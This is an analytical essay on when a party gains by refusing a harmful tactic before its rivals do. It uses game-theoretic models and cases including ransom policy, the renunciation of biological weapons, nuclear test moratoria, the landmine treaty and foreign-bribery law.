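| Unconditional | Reassures rivals who fear refusing alone, and gives other rivals nothing to lose | Nothing | Rivals exploit it, or the refuser gives way under pressure |
| Lapses if rivals have not followed by a date | Threatens rivals with the loss of the refuser's restraint | Whether rivals have stopped by then | Rivals wait for the deadline or expect an extension |
| Begins once enough others sign | Removes the risk of refusing alone | Who has signed, and later who complies | One holdout blocks it, or everyone hopes to be left out |
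| Small first step, with an invitation to match it | Lets rivals respond at little risk | Whether rivals match the step | Rivals pocket the gain or dismiss the step as trivial |

### Losing the freedom to give way

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and nobody else would pay the owner more than $16,000. Any price in between suits them both. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. If the owner knows this, she has to accept about $16,000 or lose the sale.

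The buyer gains because the owner is still free to choose, and her best remaining option is the one he wants. If she had already made a similar bet against selling for less than $20,000, there would be no sale and both would lose. His bet would also hurt him if he had misjudged the market and somebody else had offered her $18,000, because he would lose a house he would happily have bought for $18,500.

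For the five firms, a binding refusal is this kind of advantage in the assurance version, but a disadvantage in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

One practical merit of an unconditional refusal is that the refuser needs no information about anyone else. The firms that relied on a yearly corruption survey went back to bribery about a third of the time even though none of them had cheated, a mistake that an unconditional refuser never makes.

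### Refusals that expire

Suppose four of the five firms in the prisoner's dilemma stop paying bribes and announce that they will start again in a year unless the fifth stops too. The fifth firm earns 4 during that year if it keeps paying bribes. After that, it would earn 2 a year by joining the others, or 0 if they went back to bribery. If it believes the threat, it should wait until the deadline and then join.

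The firm that hasn't joined has little reason to believe the threat. The four others earn 1 each while they refuse and nothing if they go back, so they would rather extend the deadline. A lone refuser loses 2 a year, so everybody expects it to stop refusing at the deadline. But each rival gains only 1 from its restraint and would have to give up 2 to join, so the deadline limits the refuser's losses without giving any rival enough reason to follow.

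In the assurance version, an expiry date can do harm because each firm wants to know that others will still be refusing next year, and a temporary refusal is weaker evidence of that than a permanent one. The date also has to leave enough time to see how rivals respond. If it takes two years to find out whether rivals have stopped paying bribes, a one-year promise will expire before the firm knows, even if they all stopped on the first day.

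### Signing only if enough others sign

A firm can avoid the disadvantage of going first by signing a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Suppose the pledge needs all five firms and a court will enforce it once they have all signed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that signs loses nothing if another firm stays out, and gets 2 instead of 0 if everyone signs, so it can sign safely even if it distrusts every rival. No firm can gain by staying out, because that would cancel the pledge for everyone.

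One firm that will never give up bribes can block such a pledge. The organisers could lower the requirement to four signatures, and a firm that expected exactly three others to sign would still sign, since it would get 1 instead of 0. But a firm that expected all four others to sign would get 4 by staying out and only 2 by signing. Each firm would like to be the one that stays out, so the pledge turns the dilemma into a game of chicken. The best requirement is the number of firms that are open to persuasion, which the organisers often don't know.

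Treaties commonly set a minimum of this kind. The economists Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice modelled the choice in 2009 as a game in which countries first agree on the minimum and then decide separately whether to join. In the model, countries choose to set a minimum because it can lead more of them to join, although they may not require every country to do so.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a great deal of bargaining power. It came into force in 2005. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by all 44 states named in it and has never come into force.

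A related idea lets the group's level of restraint vary. In 2015, David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed in *Nature* that countries negotiate a common carbon price on the principle "I will if you will". Each country could name the highest price it would accept if all the others charged it too. All of them would then have to charge the lowest price named.

The Zurich experiment on conditional cooperation shows why this rule is powerful. Each token a student gave returned only 0.4 tokens to that student, so a selfish student gave nothing. If the lowest offer had bound all four members, a student who raised it by one token would have made everyone give one more, and so would have given 1 and received 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Even a selfish student would then have done best to offer all 20 tokens. But one reluctant member sets the level for everybody. A student who got back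 only 0.2 from each member's token would receive 0.8 for each token of their own, and would offer zero.

Klaus Schmidt and Ockenfels tested this kind of negotiation in an experiment published in 2021. Participants differed in how much they gained from a common project and how much it cost them to contribute. Groups cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment that applied equally to everyone than when each member made a separate commitment.

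### Small steps and an invitation

In 1962, with the Cold War in mind, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for rivals who distrust each other too much to sign anything. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps that the other side can check. It announces each step in advance, invites the other side to respond in whatever way it likes, and carries out the step on schedule even without a promise in return. It continues for a while without a response, and takes larger steps if the other side reciprocates. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to retaliate and gives a measured response to any attempt to exploit it.

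Suppose two rivals could each give up a tactic in ten steps. Each step takes 3 points from the side that makes it and gives both sides 2, so a side loses 1 point if its step is unmatched, and each side gains 1 if it is matched. If the rival will match either every step or none, a side that gives up the whole tactic at once gains 10 or loses 10, which is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 50% likely to reciprocate. A side that waits for each step to be matched before taking the next gains 10 or loses 1, which is worthwhile if the chance is at least one in eleven. Even if the rival matched nine steps and then stopped, the side that began would still gain 8.

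A matched step, like any small concession, reveals little about the rival's motives. Some tactics are also hard to give up in useful stages. For example, a country that fears a surprise attack gains almost nothing when its rival cuts its warheads from a thousand to nine hundred.

Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence on GRIT in 1978, much of it from games like the prisoner's dilemma, and found support for most of Osgood's points. Players tended to cooperate more with a partner who announced cooperative moves and then made them. They often took advantage of a partner who cooperated unconditionally, which is a reason to keep the ability to retaliate.

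In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A treaty banning such tests followed within two months, but his announcement may not have caused it, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting a ban. The American and Soviet nuclear initiatives of 1991 were similar in form to Kennedy's announcement.

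### Why governments break a vow never to pay

An unconditional refusal is hardest to keep when kidnappers demand a ransom. The tactic being refused is payment, which frees one hostage but may endanger others. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) dates the American policy against paying to 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum murdered the US ambassador and his deputy. If kidnappers know they will get nothing, they should have no reason to take hostages.

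In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to bind itself in advance to such a policy. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects whether a kidnapping succeeds. The terrorists then decide whether to attempt one. If they capture somebody, the government must choose whether to give in or refuse, and it learns only then how much a refusal will cost.

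In an invented example, a kidnapping attempt costs the terrorists 4 and succeeds half the time, and a ransom is worth 100 to them. If the government never pays, they lose 4 on every attempt and stop trying. But suppose one hostage in ten matters so much that the government would rather pay, even counting the later kidnappings that paying would encourage. The terrorists then expect 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 per attempt, which is more than the 4 it costs them.

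A government that would keep its vow nine times out of ten therefore gets no deterrence from it. Economists call such a policy *time inconsistent*, because the government wants to promise it beforehand but will not want to carry it out when the time comes. The government would be better off if it were unable to pay, like Schelling's buyer. Better security can also help. If attempts succeeded only 30% of the time, the terrorists would expect 3 and would give up.

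Even a vow that is always kept can fail to deter kidnappers if they want something besides the ransom. If the publicity from holding a hostage is worth 10 to them, and half their attempts succeed, they expect to gain 5 from each attempt even when the government never pays. Sandler and Arce (2007), in *Terrorism*, concluded that the case for never conceding rests on at least five unstated assumptions that seldom hold in practice.

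Governments known for refusing hostage-takers' demands have given in. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three Americans, and in 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. Lapan and Sandler's remedy is to take away the government's discretion, perhaps through a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in. Few voters would want such a rule, because it would have to hold even when a classroom of children was at stake.

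### How one payer endangers the rest

A country's refusal may also do little to protect its citizens if other countries pay. Suppose kidnappers seize foreigners from five countries in equal numbers and cannot tell their nationality beforehand. Each kidnapping costs them 4, and only one country pays ransom, at 30 per hostage. The average ransom per kidnapping is 30 ÷ 5 = 6, which exceeds the cost, so kidnapping is profitable and people from all five countries are at risk. The paying country gets its citizens back, but citizens of the other four bear much of the danger that its payments create. If the kidnappers could recognise nationality, they would take only the paying country's citizens, and refusing would protect the other four.

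The size of the payment matters too. At 15 per hostage, the average return in this example falls to 3, and kidnapping no longer pays. *The Price of a Life*, a study of kidnap insurance, warns that one unusually large ransom can set off more kidnappings, worse abuse of hostages and higher demands. Professional negotiators therefore try to convince kidnappers that the family's money has run out. Where nobody can stop ransoms altogether, keeping them small may prevent some of the harm.

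Insight Threat Intelligence reports that a review of 20 countries found significant differences between what governments say publicly about ransoms and what they do privately. Kidnappers therefore have some reason to doubt any government's vow not to pay, even one it means to keep.

### Countries that paid and countries that refused

Brandt, George and Sandler compared three groups of countries that made concessions at different rates (*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, 2016). They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. Sandler summed this up as "trading one for one", meaning that each hostage freed through a concession leads to roughly one more kidnapping (Horner, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, 2016).

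*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the American think tank New America, disputes this. It lists 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. The United States, which refuses to pay, had the most hostages, with 225. The closest comparison is between France, which often pays and had 143, and Britain, which has a similar population but does not pay and had 137.

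Neither piece of evidence settles the question. Kidnappings come in waves, so many concessions in one period would often precede many kidnappings in the next even if the concessions had no effect. Brandt and his colleagues used a model that allows for sudden shifts in the rate of kidnapping, which partly addresses this problem. New America's counts do not adjust for how many people from each country were in dangerous places, or how much the kidnappers hated that country's government. Britain, unlike France, fought in Iraq, so it might have lost many more people without its policy.

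The evidence is stronger that refusal endangers people who are already hostages. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four of its American hostages there died.

A rough calculation shows how the two disputes are related. Suppose kidnappers take 100 hostages, and free 81% if their country pays and 25% if it refuses. Refusing leaves 75 people dead or still captive. Paying leaves 19 at first, but each release may lead to more kidnappings. If each release leads to *r* more, the total number of hostages is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.81*r*), and 19% of them are never freed.

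| Policy | Further kidnappings per release | Hostages taken in total | Never freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | – | 100 | 75 |
| Pay | 0 | 100 | 19 |
| Pay | 0.5 | 168 | 32 |
| Pay | 0.92 | 392 | 75 |
| Pay | 1 | 526 | 100 |

At Sandler's rate of one for one, paying is worse in the end, because each chain of kidnappings stops only when somebody is not freed. At half that rate, paying leaves fewer than half as many people dead or captive as refusing does. The calculation assumes that refusing leads to no new kidnappings, which favours refusal. It also attributes the whole difference in survival to ransoms, although the Islamic State had other reasons to kill Americans, and it leaves out the people terrorists kill with the money. Both of these choices favour payment.

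Jenkins doubts the policy deters much. RAND researchers in the early 1970s found little correlation between how governments negotiated and whether kidnappings continued. Kidnappers may not know about a country's policy, may not believe it, or may not care, because they want attention, or concessions from another government. Whether the authorities catch and punish them seems to matter most. Jenkins still thinks the US government should not pay, and deterrence is only one reason for its policy. Releasing prisoners also undermines the courts, and ransoms pay for further attacks.

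A refusal that is only partly kept may be worse than a consistent refusal or none at all. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue a French hostage in Niger, President Nicolas Sarkozy promised fewer ransoms and more rescues. New America counts 16 French hostage deaths, 12 of them after that attempt. But France continued to pay some ransoms, including to the Islamic State in 2014. Its hostages faced more danger, while kidnappers still had reason to expect money from France.

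### Ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's data and demand money to release it. A legal ban on paying comes closer to the binding commitment that Lapan and Sandler had in mind, because a victim who pays also breaks the law. North Carolina and Florida ban their public bodies from paying.

In July 2025, the British government confirmed that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure (Leiu, 2025, *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector*). The ban would cover hospitals, councils and schools, and the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that it would extend an existing ban for government departments. Other businesses would have to notify the authorities before paying. In February 2026, *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (Goodwin, 2026) still described the ban as a proposal.

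The UK government expects the ban to make vital services a less attractive target. That will happen only if attackers choose victims who can pay, and those attackers may then turn to private companies outside the ban, as the law firm Slaughter and May warns. If attackers instead strike at random, the ban will reduce their average takings and help everyone a little, but it will not protect hospitals in particular.

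Ministers would also be under great pressure to let a hospital pay a ransom if an attack shut down its intensive care. Criminals who expected such an exception would have the most to gain from attacking the services most likely to get one.

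## What happened when states gave up weapons before their rivals did?

A government that gives up a weapon may notice no loss for decades if no war comes in which the weapon would have mattered, whereas one that refuses to pay a ransom may lose a hostage within days. This makes the decision to give up a weapon easier to keep to, but harder to judge. Sceptics argue that states give up only weapons they value little, so rivals can learn almost nothing from their restraint. Four cases, the earliest from 1958, allow a rough test of that claim.

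### Germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. The following February he extended the policy to toxins, poisons that living things produce. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how the administration reached these decisions and some of their unintended consequences.

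Before the announcement, a six-month review involving every relevant agency had concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons, a point Nixon made in private, according to his speechwriter William Safire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, still wanted to keep the option of retaliating with germs.

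Before Nixon renounced biological weapons, secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The article suggests that American planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. If so, Nixon was partly trying to persuade other governments that germ weapons were not worth the effort, although the trials suggested otherwise. The Vietnam War probably influenced his decision too. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for spraying toxic herbicides there, and Nixon could improve the country's image with an announcement that did not cover herbicides.

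Other governments could see the United States destroy its stocks and convert laboratories to civilian research, but they could not rule out a hidden reserve. Nixon could not rule one out either. A Senate inquiry revealed in 1975 that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order to destroy it.

Diplomats quickly followed Nixon's lead. Britain, which had abandoned its own offensive programme in the 1950s, had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union had insisted that any treaty cover chemical weapons as well, but it dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

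The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

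Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to gain an advantage over a rival that had given up biological weapons, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. Or they may have believed that the Americans were cheating too, in which case a more convincing renunciation might have changed their minds. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had taken a secret American programme for granted. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false evidence of such a programme.

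Disbelief is probably not the whole explanation, because Soviet biologists were also telling their leaders that genetic engineering would make germ weapons far more effective. The United States did not resume making the weapons, and Soviet cheating did the country little visible harm because it had never relied on them for its security.

### Two pauses in nuclear testing

States test nuclear weapons mainly to develop new designs, so a pause in testing slows an arms race without disarming anyone. The Soviet Union announced such a pause on 31 March 1958. It had just finished a long series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one, so the Soviet Union gave up very little at first by stopping. The United States went ahead with 35 explosions in the Pacific, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

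President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, but then neither it, the United States nor Britain tested again for almost three years. Some of Eisenhower's advisers believed that American warheads were better and that a freeze would preserve the lead, but the American weapons laboratories wanted to continue testing.

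The talks produced no treaty, and the pause weakened. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would test only if a Western one did. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing and cited the French tests among its reasons. It set off more than 50 nuclear explosions in little over two months, including the largest in history.

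Anyone with the right instruments could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but nobody outside the Soviet Union had seen the months of preparation. The United States tested underground two weeks after the Soviet series began, but it did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. When a tactic takes a long time to prepare, rivals need to be able to see the preparations. Otherwise, whoever prepares in secret gains a head start, even if everyone notices the first open breach at once.

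Mikhail Gorbachev began another Soviet pause in nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It was due to end on 1 January 1986 unless the United States joined. Ronald Reagan's administration declined because it wanted to develop new warheads and check old ones. It also objected that the Soviet Union had hurried through extra tests before stopping. Gorbachev extended his deadline repeatedly while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, shortly after the first American test of that year.

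Gorbachev had made his restraint unusually easy to check. In 1986, under a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American scientists set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This helped answer doubts about whether a test ban could be verified, but it gave the Reagan administration no reason to give up tests that it wanted whether or not a ban could be verified.

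Gorbachev announced another one-year pause in nuclear testing in October 1991. This time, the United States followed. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American tests in 1992, and President Bill Clinton later extended it. The American need for new warheads had changed much more than the Soviet offer, falling sharply once the Cold War was over. A refusal to test could therefore help to persuade the United States in 1992, although it had no effect in 1985.

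### Tactical nuclear weapons

The pause of October 1991 was part of a much larger exchange of pledges on tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and naval torpedoes, which are meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush pledged to eliminate all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush said he would do this however the Soviet Union reacted, but he invited Gorbachev to take similar steps.

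Gorbachev responded with similar pledges eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By comparison, the two countries had needed nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed in July 1991. The exchange resembled Osgood's GRIT, except that Bush began with a very large step.

Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes two origins of Bush's decision. The staff of Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and troublesome, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Defense Department policy officials, especially Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the idea. Then, in August 1991, an attempted coup against Gorbachev left the United States unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush asked for new proposals in early September, and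 the cuts he announced three weeks later went deeper than Powell's staff had advocated.

Bush was therefore giving up weapons of modest value partly to help Gorbachev secure far more dangerous ones. The danger was smaller than Bush feared, because the Soviet military had already withdrawn its tactical weapons from most of the outlying republics.

Corin gives estimates by Joshua Handler of Princeton University for the number of tactical weapons on each side.

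| | 1991 | 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 77% |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | 76–83% |

Corin puts the total withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to that time. But estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 differ by up to 6,700 weapons, more than the entire American reduction of about 5,500. Even the American figures do not always match. The United States promised to eliminate all 850 of its Lance missile warheads, yet had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

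Neither side agreed to inspections or exchanged data. Yeltsin promised to eliminate a third of Russia's sea-based tactical weapons and half of its air-launched ones, but outsiders couldn't verify those fractions without knowing the original totals. They could more easily observe where the weapons were. By mid-1992, Russia had brought its tactical weapons home from other countries, and the United States had withdrawn its own from South Korea and kept only air-delivered bombs in Europe.

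Russia said in 2018 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and put the rest in central storage. In 2020, the American government concluded that Russia had not kept its promise to eliminate the nuclear warheads for its army's short-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports a later American finding that Russia was meeting its obligations under the initiatives. Outsiders have no good way to confirm whether Russia has complied without inspections.

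The initiatives may also have changed less than the totals suggest. The United States had retired several kinds of tactical weapon before Bush spoke. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway. If he was right, the initiatives only brought the cuts forward and moved the weapons to safer places, though that would still have been valuable in the autumn of 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up.

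### Landmines

In the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, a group of states agreed never to use, make, stockpile or trade antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. That December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Its supporters chose a strict ban without the largest military powers over a weaker one that might have included them. The United States had asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines help defend the South.

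Military planners value mines because they slow an attacker and push it into places where defenders can fire on it. Mines also stay in the ground for decades, and most of the people they kill and injure are civilians. Giving them up did little to weaken the defences of a country with friendly neighbours, but it mattered rather more to one that feared a land invasion. Treaty members report to one another every year on their stocks, and outsiders can often identify new minefields from the victims and the mines themselves.

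Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines. More than 50 countries once made these mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Open trade in them between governments almost disappeared. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty also changed the behaviour of states that never joined. American forces, for example, have laid almost no antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991.

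The treaty was only partly responsible for this. The United States had suspended its exports in 1992, five years before the signing in Ottawa, and several other countries had followed, so the trade was already shrinking. Not every country showed restraint. Myanmar's army went on laying mines, and Russia has used them on an enormous scale in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024, the United States decided to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines.

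No member left the treaty in its first 25 years. Then, in March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries withdraw, and Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland have talked about producing mines again. About 160 states remain members.

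These countries left because a land war with Russia now seemed much more likely, which made going without mines more dangerous. They were not responding to cheating by a fellow refuser, since Russia had never given up mines. They also left at almost the same time, which made leaving less embarrassing for each of them. Coordination can break up a group of refusers in much the same way as it can form one.

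The treaty's exit rule may have led them to leave sooner. Withdrawal takes effect after six months' notice, but a member that is at war when the notice ends stays bound until the war is over. This should stop states from abandoning the treaty just when mines become useful, but it also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty. Several other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

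### The cases compared

| Case | Military value to the refuser | What rivals could observe | Who followed | Did the line hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Disputed, but nuclear weapons could replace them as a deterrent | Destroyed stocks and converted laboratories, but not hidden reserves | Most states signed a treaty, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it | Yes, for the United States |
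| Test pause, 1958–61 | Moderate, since both sides wanted new designs | Large explosions, but not preparations | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but not France | Until the Soviet Union resumed |
| Soviet test pause, 1985–87 | Moderate | Nearly all tests, with help from American instruments on Soviet soil | Nobody at the time | For about 18 months |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low for some American weapons, disputed for others | Withdrawals from other countries, but not total stocks | The Soviet Union within eight days, then Russia | Largely, although the United States has accused Russia of breaking part of its pledge |
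| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Low for most members, high for those that feared invasion | Members' reports and newly laid minefields | More than 160 states, and partly some outsiders | Yes for most members, but five had left by February 2026 |

### Do states give up only what they value little?

Public statements are poor evidence of what a weapon was worth. A government has a reason to call a weapon useless if it wants others to give it up too, as Nixon may have done, and to exaggerate the weapon's value if it wants credit for the sacrifice. It would also be circular to treat a state's giving up a weapon as proof that it didn't want the weapon, because then no case could count against the sceptics.

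Internal disputes are more revealing because officials have no foreign audience to impress. The Joint Chiefs in 1969 and Wolfowitz in 1991 argued internally against giving up weapons, which suggests that the weapons were worth something, at least to the officials who planned for war. But officials also defend programmes out of habit, and in both cases the president could overrule them without leaving the country exposed.

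We can also compare states that value the same weapon differently. Finland and Poland did not join the Mine Ban Treaty until 2012, long after most of Europe, and both were among the first to leave, as the sceptics would predict. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, but its border is far shorter than Finland's and much of it runs through thinly populated Arctic country.

A weapon's value to a state can also change over time. During the Cold War, the United States wanted tactical nuclear weapons to offset the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and its allies. By 2008, Russia was the weaker side, and its chief of general staff described these weapons as a restraint on NATO's large conventional forces in Europe. The reported doubts about Russia's pledge concern missiles for its ground forces, where we would expect this change to matter most.

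Low value explains a good deal, but states sometimes give up useful weapons too. Finland and the Soviet Union both accepted some disadvantage, though not permanently. Finland destroyed about a million mines and did without them for more than a decade, although it had long feared invasion and its neighbour Russia had never given them up. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests for 18 months while the United States continued testing.

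The sceptics also overlook what a state hopes to get in return. Suppose a weapon is worth 5 units to its owner, and a rival's matching weapon does the owner 8 units of harm. If giving up the weapon makes the rival 70 percentage points more likely to do the same, the owner can expect to gain 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 units, which is more than the 5 it loses, so it should go ahead. If the increase is only 50 points, it can expect to gain just 4 and should keep the weapon. A state may therefore give up something it values quite highly if the rival's version is dangerous enough and the rival is likely to respond. Bush's decision in 1991 fits this description better than it fits the idea that he was getting rid of old weapons.

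Giving up a weapon of little value can still make a treaty possible or get dangerous material out of unstable places. But the theory of reassurance suggests that a rival should learn more when a state gives up a weapon its own generals fought to keep.

### How famous cases mislead

These four cases are well known partly because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often refusals succeed. Suppose states make 100 refusals and rivals follow 20 of them. If historians write about 16 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, two-thirds of the 24 recorded cases will be successes, even though the true success rate is one in five. Failures can also be overrepresented, because a dramatic one such as the Soviet resumption of testing in 1961 attracts attention too. When a government quietly considers a weapon and never builds it, there may be no event to study.

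A second bias comes from the states' own choices. If governments mostly give up weapons they can spare, we can learn little from the record about what would happen to a state that gave up a weapon it needed. The United States and the Soviet Union kept long-range nuclear weapons throughout the biological, testing and tactical cases, so each could survive being cheated, as the United States did after 1972. A state with nothing to fall back on would take a much bigger risk.

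The first mover can also easily get too much credit, because new technology often makes a weapon obsolete for both sides at about the same time. If more accurate conventional missiles lead two rivals to scrap their nuclear artillery in the same year, the one that announces its decision first will seem to have inspired the other. The long delay between Gorbachev's first test pause and the American one in 1992 suggests that the Soviet pause had limited influence, since the United States stopped only after its own reasons for testing had weakened.

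The verdict on a refusal can also change over time. As of 2024, no state had ever left the Mine Ban Treaty, but five had left by the spring of 2026.

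## What happened when traders, scientists and parties refused first?

An exporter that stops paying bribes can lose business within the week because its competitors are bidding for the same contracts, a risk that most states don't face when they give up a weapon. The refusers in the next four cases all had such direct competitors. The United States banned foreign bribery and Britain gave up the slave trade, and each later forced many of its rivals to stop. Molecular biologists relied on their colleagues' disapproval. For fifteen years California refused to rig its electoral map, and then it copied its rivals.

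### Foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s, hundreds of American companies admitted making questionable payments abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, the first law anywhere to ban the bribery of foreign officials, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016). Other governments did not follow, and several, including West Germany's, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

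In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), the economist James Hines examined whether American firms lost business because the United States banned foreign bribery in 1977, before its rivals did. On four measures, American business in countries where bribery was common fell sharply after the ban. Hines concluded that the ban had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important, so leakage was high.

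The law may not have caused the whole decline. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts only 52 enforcement actions from 1978 to the end of 2000, about two a year, so a company that kept bribing ran little risk. Cautious firms may have left corrupt markets anyway, since their executives could go to prison. But the economist Shang-Jin Wei compared investors from several rich countries in 1997 and found that Americans avoided corrupt countries no more clearly than the others did.

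American business groups spent about a decade trying to get the American ban on foreign bribery weakened or repealed. When that failed, the companies that had lost most from the ban became the main lobby pressing the government to bind their competitors as well. In 1988, Congress told the president to seek an agreement through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In December 1997, its members and a few other states signed a convention requiring each to make foreign bribery a crime.

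A government could still pass the required law and never use it, but in 1998 Congress extended the American law to foreign companies whose bribery had some connection with the United States, often a slight one. By early 2012, foreign companies had paid nine of the ten largest penalties, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Extraterritorial Reach of the FCPA* (2012). In 2011 they made up 41% of the companies under investigation and accounted for 72% of the money paid in penalties. JGC, a Japanese engineering company, agreed that year to pay more than $200 million.

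These cases seem to have influenced foreign governments too. Kaczmarek and Newman's *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011) examined whether American prosecutions abroad affected how other countries applied their own bribery laws, and found a very strong link, according to Washington Monthly's *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (2012). One likely reason is that a government that prosecutes its own company first has a better chance of keeping the case, and the fine, at home. Local investigations may also partly explain the American prosecutions, because American prosecutors find it easier to build a case where local investigators are already at work. German and American authorities settled with the engineering company Siemens on the same day in 2008.

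In the five-firm prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 2 by paying bribes. If prosecutors catch one briber in ten, a fine of 20 cancels that gain, and a fine of 25 makes refusing the better choice even for a firm that expects every rival to bribe. A foreign ban can therefore work even if rivals' beliefs about one another don't change. But it can only reach firms that need something from the country imposing it, such as access to its banks and investors. Companies with no business in the United States have little to fear from its prosecutors, and China and India have never joined the convention.

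In February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening foreign bribery investigations for 180 days. He argued that enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage, as their lobbyists had in the 1980s. New guidelines in June told prosecutors to concentrate on bribery that helped criminal cartels, threatened national security or took business from identifiable American companies, and to leave routine business practices alone. The United States thus relaxed its own refusal to bribe but kept the power to punish foreign rivals that did.

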